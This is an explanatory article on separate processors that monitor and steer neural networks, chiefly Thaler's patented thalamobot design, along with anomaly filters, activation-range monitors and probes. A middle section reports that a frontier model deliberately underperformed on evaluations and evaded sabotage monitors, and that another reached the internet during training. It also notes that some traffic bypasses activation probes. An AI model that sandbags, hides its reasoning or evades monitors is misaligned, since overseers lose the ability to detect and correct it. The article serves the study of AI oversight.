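# Separate processors that monitor a neural network's internal activity and steer it with noise or reinforcement

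## What it means to watch and steer a network from a separate processor

A supervisory processor is computing hardware that monitors the internal activity of a neural network running elsewhere, called the watched network, and changes that network's behaviour according to what it finds. It does this mainly by raising or lowering the amount of random noise in the watched network, or by strengthening some of the network's pathways so that they become more likely to activate again. Stephen Thaler's US patent application *Device and Method for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience* (2015) describes the whole arrangement. Most other systems have only some of its parts, and their builders often include them for quite different reasons.

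### A network small enough to work out by hand

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Units usually sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

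An example network has two inputs, a middle layer of two units, A and B, and one output unit. The connections into A have weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and those into B have weights of 1.0 and −0.25. A connects to the output with a weight of 0.5 and B with a weight of 1.0. A and B also follow a common rule that sets a unit's activation to zero if the sum of its weighted inputs is negative.

If the inputs are 1 and 2, A's activation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0 and B's is 1.0 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The output is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0.

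The activations belong to this one input, and the next input replaces them. The six weights stay as they are from one input to the next, and they hold whatever the network has learned. So an outsider who wants the output to be 1.5 has a choice. One option is to add 0.5 to B's activation while the network is running. Another is to double the weight between B and the output, from 1.0 to 2.0. At that moment the two interventions look identical from outside, and they come apart afterwards:

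| Intervention | Output for inputs 1 and 2, at the time | Same inputs, later | Inputs 2 and 0, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Add 0.5 to B's activation, once | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Double the weight from B to the output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The change to the activation applies only to the current input, but the change to the weight lasts and also alters the network's answer to an input that nobody considered when making it.

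Training is the ordinary way of changing weights. Suppose the right answer for inputs 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the output of 1.0 is 0.5 too low. A standard training rule adjusts each weight into the output unit by the error, times the activation that came along that connection, times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and B's from 1.0 to 1.025, and the output rises to about 1.06. With a learning rate of 1, the weights rise to 1.0 and 1.25 and the output becomes 1.625, which is too high. A full training step would also adjust the four earlier weights. In Thaler's design, the supervisory processor can influence the watched network by raising the learning rate at a chosen moment, so that whatever pattern is active then changes the weights more.

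Noise means random changes to a network's weights or activations. Noise in the weights can be temporary. Thaler describes a cycle in which the system picks weights at random, varies them, and then lets them return to their original values. But if the network is learning while the noise is on, training can make its effects last, and Thaler proposes using this to make parts of a network forget.

Reinforcement here means any change that makes a pattern or pathway more likely to recur. The term is broader than "reinforcement learning", a family of training methods based on reward. Doubling B's outgoing weight, for example, reinforces the pathway through B. Activation steering has a similar effect by adding a chosen set of numbers to the activations during a run, but the effect ends when the adding stops.

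### Reading, judging and acting

A supervisory processor works in a loop. It first reads the watched network's activity, which in the small network means copying the activations of A (1.0) and B (0.5). It then checks whether those values require intervention. If they do, it acts on the network and reads again to measure the effect.

The supervisory processor needs a rule or a second trained network to judge the activity it reads, because the numbers 1.0 and 0.5 don't by themselves indicate a good idea, a fault or a lie. The quality of those judgments limits how well the loop can work. Thaler divides this work between a filter, which discards unchanged activity and passes on what is new, and a critic, a network or rule that scores the new patterns for merit. If the critic finds nothing of merit, the supervisory processor raises the noise. If the critic finds something valuable, the noise can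 stop and learning can begin.

The action can be manual or indirect. A monitor that alerts an engineer, who then halts a training run, also closes the loop, but more slowly.

### Why anyone would want this

Thaler's main purpose is to find new ideas. Without noise, a trained network mostly reproduces what it has learned. Noise pushes it towards outputs that resemble its stored patterns without matching them, and a critic selects the few worth keeping. According to Thaler, this works only within a narrow range of noise levels, below which the network reproduces memories and above which it produces nonsense, so he wants a monitor to adjust the level rather than leaving it fixed.

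A second purpose is to keep a learning system in a useful state. Suppose that training has driven the weights into B down to −1.0 and −0.25, and that the inputs are never negative. B's sum can then never rise above zero, so B stays silent whatever the input. Ordinary training cannot repair this, because the correction to B's outgoing weight is the error multiplied by B's activation, which is zero. The corrections to its incoming weights are also zero, because small changes to those weights leave the activation at zero. The network still produces an output, 0.5 instead of 1.0 for inputs 1 and 2, but that output alone doesn't reveal that B is silent. A monitor that reads the middle layer can find the silent unit quickly, and a burst of noise in the incoming weights may revive it.

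The third purpose is to catch unfamiliar inputs or unwanted behaviour. A simple method for catching unfamiliar inputs, which Thaler also uses, is to train a network to copy its input. The network tends to copy familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The distance between the input and its copy is called the reconstruction error, and a high value suggests that the input is unlike the training data. For example, the error is about 0.22 if the pair (1, 2) comes back as (0.9, 2.2), but about 5.3 if (5, −3) comes back as (1.5, 1.0).

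Unwanted behaviour is harder, and the current interest in it comes mostly from large language models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers have relied heavily on reading it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review the actions and reasoning text of another.

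That text is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company still concluded that it needed ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

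The trend probably extends beyond one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over the steps it does write. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. These findings are a good reason to try reading activations instead, though they are not evidence that activations will be easier to interpret.

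### Four questions to ask of any system

The word "monitor" covers so many arrangements that it tells a reader very little by itself. Four questions sort them out:

- Does the system read the watched network's internal states, or only its outputs?
- Does it run on hardware separate from the watched network?
- Does it adjust the level of noise?
- Does it reinforce particular patterns or pathways?

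A yes to one implies nothing about the others.

The small network can produce the same output from different internal states. Inputs of 1 and 2 gave an output of 1.0, with activations of 1.0 and 0.5 in the middle layer. Inputs of 0 and 8 also give an output of 1.0, but A's activation is 2.0 and B's is zero. A monitor can distinguish the two cases by reading the middle layer, but not by reading the output alone.

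For the first question, a model's chain of thought counts as output, because it is text the network produces and a monitor can read it without access to activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls it "internal reasoning", with some justification. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning treats these texts largely as it treats activations, shaping them only through the final answer they lead to. They may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

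Requiring separate hardware is stricter than requiring a separate program, because two programs can share one processor and compete for its time. Many of the claims in Thaler's application put the monitor on a second processor, but the description also allows the generating network and its monitor to communicate inside a single computer.

Ordinary training commonly involves both noise and reinforcement. Some training methods switch off a random share of units at a fixed rate, and every training method strengthens some connections. A system therefore counts as steering the network only if the monitor's output determines how much noise to apply or what to strengthen.

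For one claim in Thaler's application, the answer to all four questions is yes. In that claim, a monitor on a second processor reads the states of many small networks on the first, and a recognition system judges the merit of those states and controls both the injection of noise and the reinforcement of learning. However, a patent claim defines what an applicant wants to protect, so it doesn't prove that the machine does anything useful.

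OpenAI's monitoring is an example of a partial system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company's expanded system has four layers. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The next uses an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, in case they missed something. But its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and its employees' use of the coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the system reads only text for that traffic. The reviewer is a separate model, but it may or may not run on separate hardware.

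When this system finds a serious problem, it alerts people. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September 2026 in which a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This loop of reading, judging and acting worked without adjusting noise or using reinforcement. It may not have involved reading activations either, because frontier training runs bypass the probes.

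## Thaler's design: a network that generates ideas and a second machine that watches it

Thaler developed the full design in stages. His 1997 patent describes a noisy network that produces ideas and a second network that picks out the good ones. His 2008 patent lets both networks learn from the results. Only the 2015 application replaces the single generating network with thousands of small ones and puts the monitor on a separate machine.

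### One generator and one critic

US patent 5,659,666, Thaler's *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (1997), pairs two neural networks, a generator and a critic. The generator has learned a field, such as car designs or nursery songs. Increasing noise makes its outputs drift away from what it learned. The critic receives those outputs and has learned to recognise the useful ones.

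Thaler illustrates the effect of noise with a generator that has learned to produce images of cows and birds. Light noise makes it produce ordinary cows and birds, while stronger noise yields mixtures, such as a flying cow. The critic can score each mixture, and a separate program can store the promising ones. In another example, one car design had to get at least 30 miles per gallon, cost less than $25,000 and please its users. Another had to reach 60 miles per hour in under eight seconds and have a top speed of at least 150.

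The noise can be random inputs or cuts to the generator's connections. To produce procedures, Thaler cuts connections in a recurrent network, whose outputs return as its next inputs, so that it generates a series of steps. The critic can also send signals back, and one claim uses this feedback to adjust the noise. The idea of a critic controlling noise therefore goes back to 1997. But this critic reads only finished outputs, and it can be a program that checks a few criteria instead of a neural network.

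The main weakness was that Thaler trained both networks in advance, so the device couldn't learn from its own successes and failures. He acknowledges this in US patent 7,454,388, *Device for the autonomous bootstrapping of useful information* (2008), which adds a trial in which the device carries out a pattern from the generator as a plan, measures the effect, and then trains both networks. The generator learns the patterns that had a good effect, and the critic learns how patterns relate to effects, which should improve its later judgments. A bad effect can trigger the reverse, which Thaler calls detraining.

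In a version for path planning, the generator proposes routes through an environment, and a second network or a set of rules uses sensor data to score each one. The generator then learns the routes with the best scores, and the scores also determine how much noise it receives. After learning, noise can make the generator reproduce the stored routes. More generally, noise can also degrade stored patterns into variants that the next round can build on.

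Thaler says that such a device can start with no learning. It then depends heavily on whatever measures the effects, and the claims allow almost anything in that role, including a person, a camera, a sonar device or a rule. One claim covers a partly random process.

Critics that train other networks existed before 2008. In Paul Werbos's "3-brain" patents of the early 2000s, which concern decision and control systems, critic networks learn to estimate how well things will go in the long run. Their estimates then train a controller, the network that chooses actions. Thaler's path planner is similar because it also learns from a judgment about consequences. But Werbos's critics are meant to produce a controller that acts well, while Thaler wants a continuing supply of new patterns, so noise matters as much as training in his design.

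### From one network to thousands

With a single generator, the designer knows which network to disturb and which outputs to read. In 2015 Thaler wanted a generator made of many small networks, or modules, closer in scale to the brain's cortex. Nobody can know in advance which modules will produce a needed idea, so his design applies noise to potentially all of them and searches for places where something new appears.

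The search is difficult because the interesting event may involve only five of 10,000 modules. Thaler argues that ordinary data links are too slow to report the state of so many modules, so he prefers to have a second machine watch them on a screen. He calls the generator a "compound imagitron" and the second machine a "thalamobot", after the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that, in his account, monitors the cortex and triggers the release of chemical messengers across it. In his design, extra noise stands in for stress chemicals and extra learning for reward chemicals.

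The three designs compare as follows on the four questions from the previous section:

| | 1997 patent | 2008 patent | 2015 application |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the critic or monitor reads | Outputs of the generator | Outputs of the generator | States of modules inside the generator |
| Separate hardware | Not required | Not required | Required in three of the four main claims |
| Control of noise | In some claims | In some claims | In some claims |
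| Reinforcement | No | Yes | In some claims |

Claim 1, the broadest in the 2015 application, requires only an input device that captures the states of "a model of the environment", a filter that finds changes in those states, and a critic that judges the changes. Claim 8 adds the separate computer, claim 14 adds control of noise, and claim 16 adds learning. A brain scan counts as a model of the environment, so the watched system doesn't have to be artificial.

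The European search report on Thaler's application, published in 2017, cites earlier work close to this design. The patent examiners marked a 2011 conference paper by Xianmin Wei, on using neural networks to identify anomalies in images, as particularly relevant on its own. They marked a 2009 study of noise injection in training as relevant in combination with other work. The parts of the design therefore had precedents, and any novelty lies mostly in how Thaler combined them.

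In the United States, the application became patent 10,423,875 on 24 September 2019, under a new title, *Electro-optical device and method for identifying and inducing topological states* (Thaler, 2019). The new title omits the original's reference to "unified sentience" and puts the optical link first, but the abstract stayed the same. Examination often narrows claims, so the application's 57 claims show what Thaler proposed but may differ from what the granted patent protects.

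A second US patent in Thaler's family of filings followed in August 2023. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024* lists another, with almost the same title, from August 2024. Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, calls the system DABUS and announced the 2019 patent as "arguably the successor to deep learning".

### How modules form a chain

In Thaler's musical example, 10,000 modules learn 10,000 random melodies, each a single bar of four notes. Every module is a small network that reproduces its input, and its reconstruction error shows how familiar a melody is to that module.

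Suppose one module has learned the melody 1-3-5-3, where the numbers stand for notes of a scale. Noise in its weights makes it produce 1-3-5-4 instead. The system broadcasts the altered melody to all the other modules, and each tries to copy it.

One module returns 1-3-6-4. One note is off by one step, so the reconstruction error is 1. Another module returns 2-5-5-1, with an error of about 3.7. If no module has an error below 1, the first module joins the chain, and its version becomes the second bar of the tune. The system then broadcasts 1-3-6-4, and the search begins again.

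The result is a chain of modules in which the output of each one triggers the next. Because a module responds only to something close to the patterns it has learned, each bar is a variation on the one before. Thaler reports that the chains frequently return to their opening theme, forming a closed loop that can serve as a melody. Any chain that keeps growing must eventually loop back to a module it has already used, because the number of modules is fixed. It is less certain to return to the opening theme after a few bars, but a loop that does is more useful to a composer.

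Similarity alone can't link a problem to its solution, because the two may look nothing alike. Thaler therefore describes other ways to link them. In one, a module recognises an incoming pattern, but noise makes it output a quite different pattern, which a third module recognises. The middle module then trains on the pair until it reliably turns the incoming pattern into the outgoing one. It now links two other memories instead of storing one of its own.

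Modules can also train while a chain is forming. This moves their memories closer together, so even light noise can set off the same chain again. Thaler calls such a chain a latent idea, and it can form without the thalamobot detecting it.

### What the second machine sees and does

While the modules exchange patterns, the generator's computer displays their states on a monitor. Thaler describes an experiment with this part of the system in which he trained 10,000 modules on random bytes, patterns of eight binary digits. Each module had eight inputs, a middle layer of four units and eight outputs, so it had to compress a byte before reproducing it.

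When Thaler gave all the modules the same byte, each had a reconstruction error between 0 and 1, and the monitor displayed the errors as shades of grey from 0 to 255. A camera read the picture, and the thalamobot turned it into an output pattern, but Thaler reports no accuracy for that step. As he describes it, the experiment involved no chains and no commands back to the generator, so it tested the display and the camera rather than the whole loop.

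In the musical example, the camera again watches a display of the modules' errors or activations. A new melody appears as successive changes in its modules' patches. Thaler suggests a rate of about 30 frames a second or more. He also allows for other links, such as a loudspeaker tone whose pitch and length indicate a module's position, or a virtual-reality model of the generator that the thalamobot could move through. He prefers the camera, but some versions have no display at all.

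The anomaly filter removes the parts of the picture that hardly change from frame to frame, which make up most of it. The filter can be a network that has adapted to the normal picture, or a program that subtracts one frame from the next. In one version, Thaler divides a camera frame of 640 by 480 pixels into squares of eight by eight pixels and gives each square its own network, for a total of 4,800 networks with roughly a thousand neurons each. He admits that running these networks alone would severely slow most multi-core machines of the time.

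Newly active chains pass through the filter. The thalamobot can also use a rhythm filter, which detects slow, irregular flicker, because Thaler found that noisy networks produce new patterns less regularly than memories. He doesn't consider slowness alone a sufficient sign of novelty. A memory buffer records the order in which the modules joined, since the same musical bars in a different order make a different tune.

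The extracted melody then goes to the critics. The reward detector is a network that links patterns of chaining with past benefits, and the penalty detector links them with past harms. For music, Thaler suggests sampling popular songs to judge which four-note sequences go together, so a reward detector might favour a melody whose bars follow one another as they do in those songs.

If the verdict is good, the thalamobot lowers the noise and raises the learning rate. As the modules in the loop continue to train, the melody becomes easier to trigger again. If the verdict is bad, the thalamobot raises the noise, which breaks up the chain and starts others. A timer can also raise the noise as the search goes on, which Thaler compares to frustration. The next camera frames show what the command did, and the cycle begins again.

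Thaler describes the music only up to the point where the melodies reach the critics. The verdicts and commands come from his general description of the system. The 1997 patent printed 50 musical themes from a single example, but the 2015 application prints none.

### Three levels of noise

Thaler describes three modes of operation, which differ mainly in how much noise the generator receives.

When no noise is added, outside data enters the modules and the thalamobot looks for unusual chains that the data sets off. Thaler lists computer network traffic as one source, so the system might detect that two kinds of traffic have begun to occur together. He says that this mode runs without learning, but then calls it "baseline training". The modules must learn their patterns at some point, and his description doesn't make clear when.

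With a low level of noise, a new input can set off several chains. A blurred shape on a security camera, for example, might activate one chain of modules that have learned to recognize dogs and another of modules that have learned to recognize people. The thalamobot adjusts the noise until the modules settle on one consistent interpretation, then triggers learning to store it.

At higher levels of noise, the generator is mostly unaffected by outside input and recombines what it has learned. Thaler calls this dreaming, or "eyes shut" discovery. The musical case is an example of this if noise starts the melody, although an outside tune could start one too.

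The system can also alternate between noisy and quiet periods. When the noise is high, it affects the thalamobot as well as the generator, and chains form that no critic examines. When the noise falls, some of these chains activate again as memories, and the thalamobot, now less disturbed by noise, can judge them. Thaler compares this to people returning to a problem after a break. He doesn't discuss the risk that the modules may learn chains during the noisy period that a critic would have rejected, which the thalamobot must then find and erase.

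### Helping the monitor keep up

The thalamobot can examine the screen one small area at a time, using an attention window that moves around the display. A positioning network, also subjected to noise, produces one location after another, while a checking network looks for anything unusual inside the window. When it finds something, it reduces the noise in the positioning network, and the window settles on that spot. This noise determines where the monitor looks and has no direct effect on the generator.

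Thaler had already claimed such a window in 2008, for finding objects in a scene. In 2015, the display of modules replaced the scene. At one point the application credits the idea to patent 7,545,388, but the European record of Thaler's filing lists that patent under another inventor, Burton Wright. Thaler almost certainly meant his own patent, 7,454,388, which he cites correctly elsewhere.

A window saves work, but a chain can appear and vanish outside it. Thaler expects the most extreme novelty to appear as a single, fleeting pattern, so a wandering window may be least reliable at catching the ideas he most wants.

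Forming the chains also takes a lot of computation. If every broadcast goes to all the other modules, a chain of eight modules chosen from 10,000 needs seven broadcasts and about 70,000 attempts at copying. To reduce the number of attempts, the thalamobot can contain an associative memory, a network that learns which modules have linked together in the past. In Thaler's example, eight modules have formed a chain, and the memory identifies two others that would probably complete it. The generator then tries those two before the rest.

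A memory of past chains tends to suggest familiar ones. To counter this, Thaler applies random signals to the memory's inputs so that it proposes alternative endings. The thalamobot then helps choose what the generator will produce, in addition to watching and judging it, so a critic that later approves the chain is partly approving the thalamobot's own suggestion.

Thaler also worries that a single monitor will become a bottleneck, so he allows for several. They can divide one display among them or each watch a separate one, and in his preferred version another network combines their responses into a single pattern. Noise that spreads through the whole generator can't be adjusted separately for each thalamobot, and he doesn't explain what happens to it if one finds a promising chain while another finds only failures.

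### Judging a chain by its shape or location

An ordinary critic gives an idea a numerical score, for example from 0 to 10. Thaler proposes that the thalamobot instead recognise a chain by its shape, its location on the display, or the way its modules connect. It usually evaluates a second chain, which forms in reaction to the idea from modules that hold related memories, rather than the idea itself. Thaler calls this reaction an "associative gestalt".

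Imagination Engines illustrates this process with a toothbrush that DABUS might have invented. One chain of modules would link hog whiskers, the relation "embedded in" and a bamboo stalk. That chain would set off a second one, which links scraping teeth, removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding tooth decay, in that order. The last module in the second chain could be a "hot button", which stands for something very good or very bad. When a hot button joins a chain, the system strengthens or weakens everything connected to it.

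In the 2015 application, the thalamobot might look for a reaction of a particular shape, such as a ring of a certain size around a certain point on the display. It adds noise to spoil the idea if that ring has come to stand for failure, and raises the learning rate if it stands for success.

Thaler prefers shapes partly for philosophical reasons. Some people argue that numbers cannot reproduce feelings, and he presents the reacting chain as a machine's subjective response to its own idea. The mechanism would work the same way whether or not anyone accepts that description.

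It also depends on numbers more than he suggests. He wants the learning rate to rise "in proportion to the promise" of an idea, so something must still measure the promise. A location on the screen has meaning only because certain modules are placed there. A ring around a certain point mostly shows which modules took part, and a program could get that from a list. The connections between modules are more likely to hold information that a single score would lose, because they preserve the order and structure of the reaction.

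Imagination Engines says that DABUS has no identifiable separate generator or critic, because ideas and their consequences grow together in the same collection of modules. Only two parts remain outside: a set of filters, which send nothing back, and a sensor that detects hot buttons and triggers the response. The 2015 application permits both this arrangement and the more conventional one, since the critic can be in either the thalamobot or the generator.

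A critic on separate hardware can stay free of the noise that disturbs the generator. If the generator's own modules form the judgment, the noise that distorts an idea can also distort the reaction to it, and the thalamobot then acts on a judgment it can't independently check.

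## How a monitor reads internal states and what it can detect

A supervisory processor can't evaluate thousands of activations one at a time, so it must first reduce them to a few numbers. It can compare current activity with a record of normal activity, which requires no labelled examples but shows only that something is unusual. The alternative is to train a detector on labelled examples of one property, such as spam or deception, but it then detects little else. Thaler's filters and the runtime monitors for image classifiers mostly use comparison, while probes on language models need labelled examples.

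### Anomaly filters

Thaler's anomaly filter relies on reconstruction error. The byte-copying modules from his 10,000-module experiment, with their middle layers of four units, make a convenient example. Suppose that one of them has learned the byte 10110010 and later receives the exact opposite. With invented outputs, the errors work out like this:

| | Pattern in | Pattern out | Straight-line error | Root-mean-square error | Shade of grey |
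|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar byte | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0.9 0.1 0.8 0.9 0.2 0.1 0.9 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Unfamiliar byte | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 0.6 0.4 0.7 0.5 0.3 0.5 0.6 0.4 | 1.71 | 0.60 | 154 |

The straight-line error is the square root of the sum of the eight squared differences. The root-mean-square error is the square root of one-eighth of that sum. Thaler allows either, but he probably used the root-mean-square error, because his display ran from 0 to 1 and the straight-line error between two bytes can reach about 2.8. The last column converts the root-mean-square error to the shade that the camera would pick up.

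The error is informative because the middle layer is narrow. A network with eight middle units could learn to pass every byte through unchanged, and its error would be low for everything. Four units that were only on or off could distinguish just 16 of the 256 possible bytes. Real activations also take values in between, so the limit is less strict, but the module still has to reproduce its training patterns more accurately than others.

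A module can join a chain in the generator when the error is low, while the anomaly filter passes on patterns with a high error. Thaler gives no numerical threshold for either.

For a single noisy network, Thaler describes using a copy that receives no noise to check everything the noisy network produces. The copy reproduces genuine memories well and altered ones badly, so its error measures how new an output is compared with what the network has learned. Nonsense also produces a high error because it is new too. No anomaly filter can separate good ideas from nonsense, so Thaler's design needs critics.

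A simpler filter subtracts each camera frame from the next. If three modules appear as greys of 40, 200 and 90 in one frame and 40, 130 and 92 in the next, the differences are 0, 70 and 2, and a threshold of 10 passes only the second. This needs little computation and no training, but the filter compares only consecutive frames. It registers a change when a well-known melody starts again, but a new pattern that appears and holds steady drops out almost at once. A shade that drifts by 2 per frame never crosses the threshold, although at 30 frames a second it changes by 60 every second. A trained filter can ignore the familiar melody, but if it keeps learning, it can also learn to ignore a fault.

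Thaler's version with 4,800 networks, one for each small square of the image, also locates the change. He doesn't specify how the modules would fit on the screen. If 10,000 of them filled it evenly, each would take up about 31 pixels, so a 64-pixel square would cover about two modules.

A chain of five modules would then usually span several squares, so the local networks could miss new associations between modules. Suppose two modules in distant squares are each active quite often but have never been active together until now. Both local networks receive a familiar picture, so both have a low error. The new association is what Thaler hopes to find, but only a filter that covers both squares could detect it. A single network for the whole screen would need 307,200 inputs, even in black and white.

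Adaptive filters also respond to any signal they can't predict, even a meaningless one. The emergency light in *Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* (2019), a patent application based on Thaler's theories, exploits this by flashing at irregular intervals, about four times a second on average, so that an anomaly filter can't learn the rhythm and keeps flagging the light. The application warns against drawing the flashes from a small library of sequences, because the filter could adapt to the repeats. Meaningless flicker inside a noisy generator could keep setting off a filter in the same way.

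### Rhythm filters

Thaler's rhythm filter ignores what the patterns look like and counts how quickly they arrive. It takes the number of noise cycles, N, that a network needs to produce N0 successive patterns, and calculates

D0 = ln N0 / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. A network that produces 100 patterns in 200 cycles has a D0 of 4.61 / 5.30, or 0.87. If it needs 10,000 cycles for the same 100 patterns, D0 falls to 4.61 / 9.21, or 0.50. Thaler calls D0 a fractal dimension and treats a low value as a sign that the network is producing something new.

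In support of this, Thaler describes a series of trials that held N0 fixed and measured N. He reports that D0 rose linearly with 1/ln N, but this follows from the formula. With N0 fixed at 100, D0 equals 4.61 multiplied by 1/ln N, so the points would fall on a straight line whatever the values of N. The graph could be evidence only if he had measured D0 in another way, for example from how the patterns clustered in time. He doesn't explain which method he used.

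Thaler also appeals to theory. His *Synaptic Perturbation and Consciousness* (2014) derives an equation for the novelty and rhythm of noisy networks from fractional Brownian motion, a model of random movement in which each step can depend on earlier ones. Such a derivation might explain why patterns arrive as they do, but it doesn't provide experimental evidence for a claim that rests on a definition.

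The claim that new patterns arrive more slowly than memories could turn out to be wrong. To test it, someone would have to score novelty separately and compare the scores with the timing. Thaler says he found the link in both theory and experiment, using the noise-free copy to judge novelty. But the 2015 application doesn't give the number of trials, the novelty scores or how often the rhythm would have misled a monitor.

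D0 also mixes up slowness with irregularity, although Thaler wants to detect both. Here are two invented streams of patterns:

| Stream | Patterns after 100 cycles | Patterns after 10,000 cycles | D0 at 10,000 cycles | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Thinning out over time | 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the streams the same score because it uses only the final count. The growth exponent in the last column distinguishes them because it compares two counts, dividing the rise in ln N0 by the rise in ln N.

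The emergency light comes closer to measuring irregularity. It flashes whenever a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one with each coin flip, crosses a baseline. The crossings come in clusters with long gaps between them. On average, a walk has to run four times as long to produce twice as many crossings, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. *Devices and Methods for Attracting Enhanced Attention* proposes checking this by calculating how the number of crossings scales with time, which a single count can't show.

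D0 also depends on how long a stream is observed. A steady stream of one pattern every two cycles has a D0 of 0.87 after 100 patterns and 0.93 after 10,000. A thalamobot would therefore have to compare streams at the same N0. It would also have to know how many noise cycles pass between camera frames. If ten cycles passed between frames and the thalamobot counted frames instead of cycles, the slow stream above would score 0.67 instead of 0.50.

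The formula doesn't help with the single, fleeting pattern that Thaler expects from the most extreme novelty, because N0 is then 1, its logarithm is zero, and D0 is zero however long the wait was. Slowness also doesn't always indicate novelty. According to Thaler, a network produces memories fastest at a critical level of noise. Well below that level, it is slow but still produces mostly memories. This supports his caution about relying on slowness, yet one version of his thalamobot can use the rhythm filter in place of the anomaly filter.

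### Recording the normal range of activations

An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of answers, so one trained on ten kinds of clothing will label a picture of a dog as an item of clothing. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) tried to detect such inputs by recording the activations that each class normally produces.

The method starts with a trained network and a set of labelled images. The monitor runs the images through the network, keeps those that the network classifies correctly, and copies their activations from a layer near the output. For each class, it records the lowest and highest activation of every unit, and these ranges together form a box. When a new image arrives, the network predicts its class and the monitor checks whether the activations fall inside the box for that class. If they don't, the monitor issues a warning instead of the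 prediction.

In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, the layer has two units. Four images of one class produce activations of (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for that class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for the other class runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. A new image that produces (0.45, 0.47) falls inside the first box and outside the second, so the monitor accepts the network's answer if it names the first class and rejects it if it names the other.

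Images in one class can look quite different from one another, so a single box around all their activations may contain a lot of empty space. The monitor can therefore sort the activations into clusters and draw a box around each. It can also watch several layers and accept an answer only if the activations fall inside a box for that class in every layer. Each box needs only two stored numbers per unit, however many images were used to build it.

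But the boxes don't capture how units vary together. In the example, the first box includes (0.30, 0.51), although the only training image with 0.30 for the first unit had the lowest value for the second. A single odd training image can also permanently enlarge a box. An unfamiliar image triggers no warning if its activations fall inside the right box.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on four standard image datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes, such as the digits 0 to 4, and then tested it on all of them. They counted a warning as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong, so the results combine detection of new classes with detection of mistakes on familiar ones.

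They compared the boxes with a method that reads only the output. Classifiers commonly give each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and a monitor can reject any answer with a score below, say, 0.9. This worked poorly for networks trained on few classes. In a clothing test with three known classes and one unknown, the network tended to give the unknown items scores near 0 or 1, much as it did for items from the known classes, so the output alone was little help in detecting its errors.

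The boxes also took little computing time. On a laptop, building them from 60,000 digit images took about eight seconds, plus 159 seconds for the clustering. Checking 10,000 new images across four layers took two seconds. An earlier monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, which used logical formulas instead of ranges, took 48 seconds to build and 17 to run on a single layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units. Henzinger and colleagues also tried a tighter shape that added limits on each pair of units, but it took 121 seconds to run and did worse on one layer than plain boxes did on four.

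False warnings depended on how well the training images covered each class. When Henzinger and colleagues built the boxes from both the training images and the test images of known classes, the false warnings disappeared and detection barely declined. That is a best case, because no real monitor can train in advance on the inputs it will judge. The traffic-sign dataset was more realistic, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. The boxes were too tight as a result, and the researchers had to use coarser clusters and enlarge every box by 10%.

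The method dates from when networks were much smaller, and it probably wouldn't transfer well to a large language model without changes. Suppose each unit has a 0.1% chance of falling outside its recorded range on a normal input. If the units vary independently, all of them stay within range on about 96% of normal inputs when there are 40 units, but on fewer than 2% when there are 4,000. Real units don't vary independently, so the true figure would be higher, but a monitor for a large layer would still have to widen the ranges or tolerate some units outside them.

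### Probes on language models

A probe looks for one chosen property instead of anything unusual. The simplest kind is linear: it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is the constant.

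In the two cases where the small example network gave the same output, units A and B had activations of 1.0 and 0.5 the first time and 2.0 and 0 the second. A probe with a weight of 2 for A, a weight of −3 for B and a constant of 0 gives the first case a total of 0.5, which becomes a probability of 0.62. It gives the second case a total of 4, which becomes a probability of 0.98.

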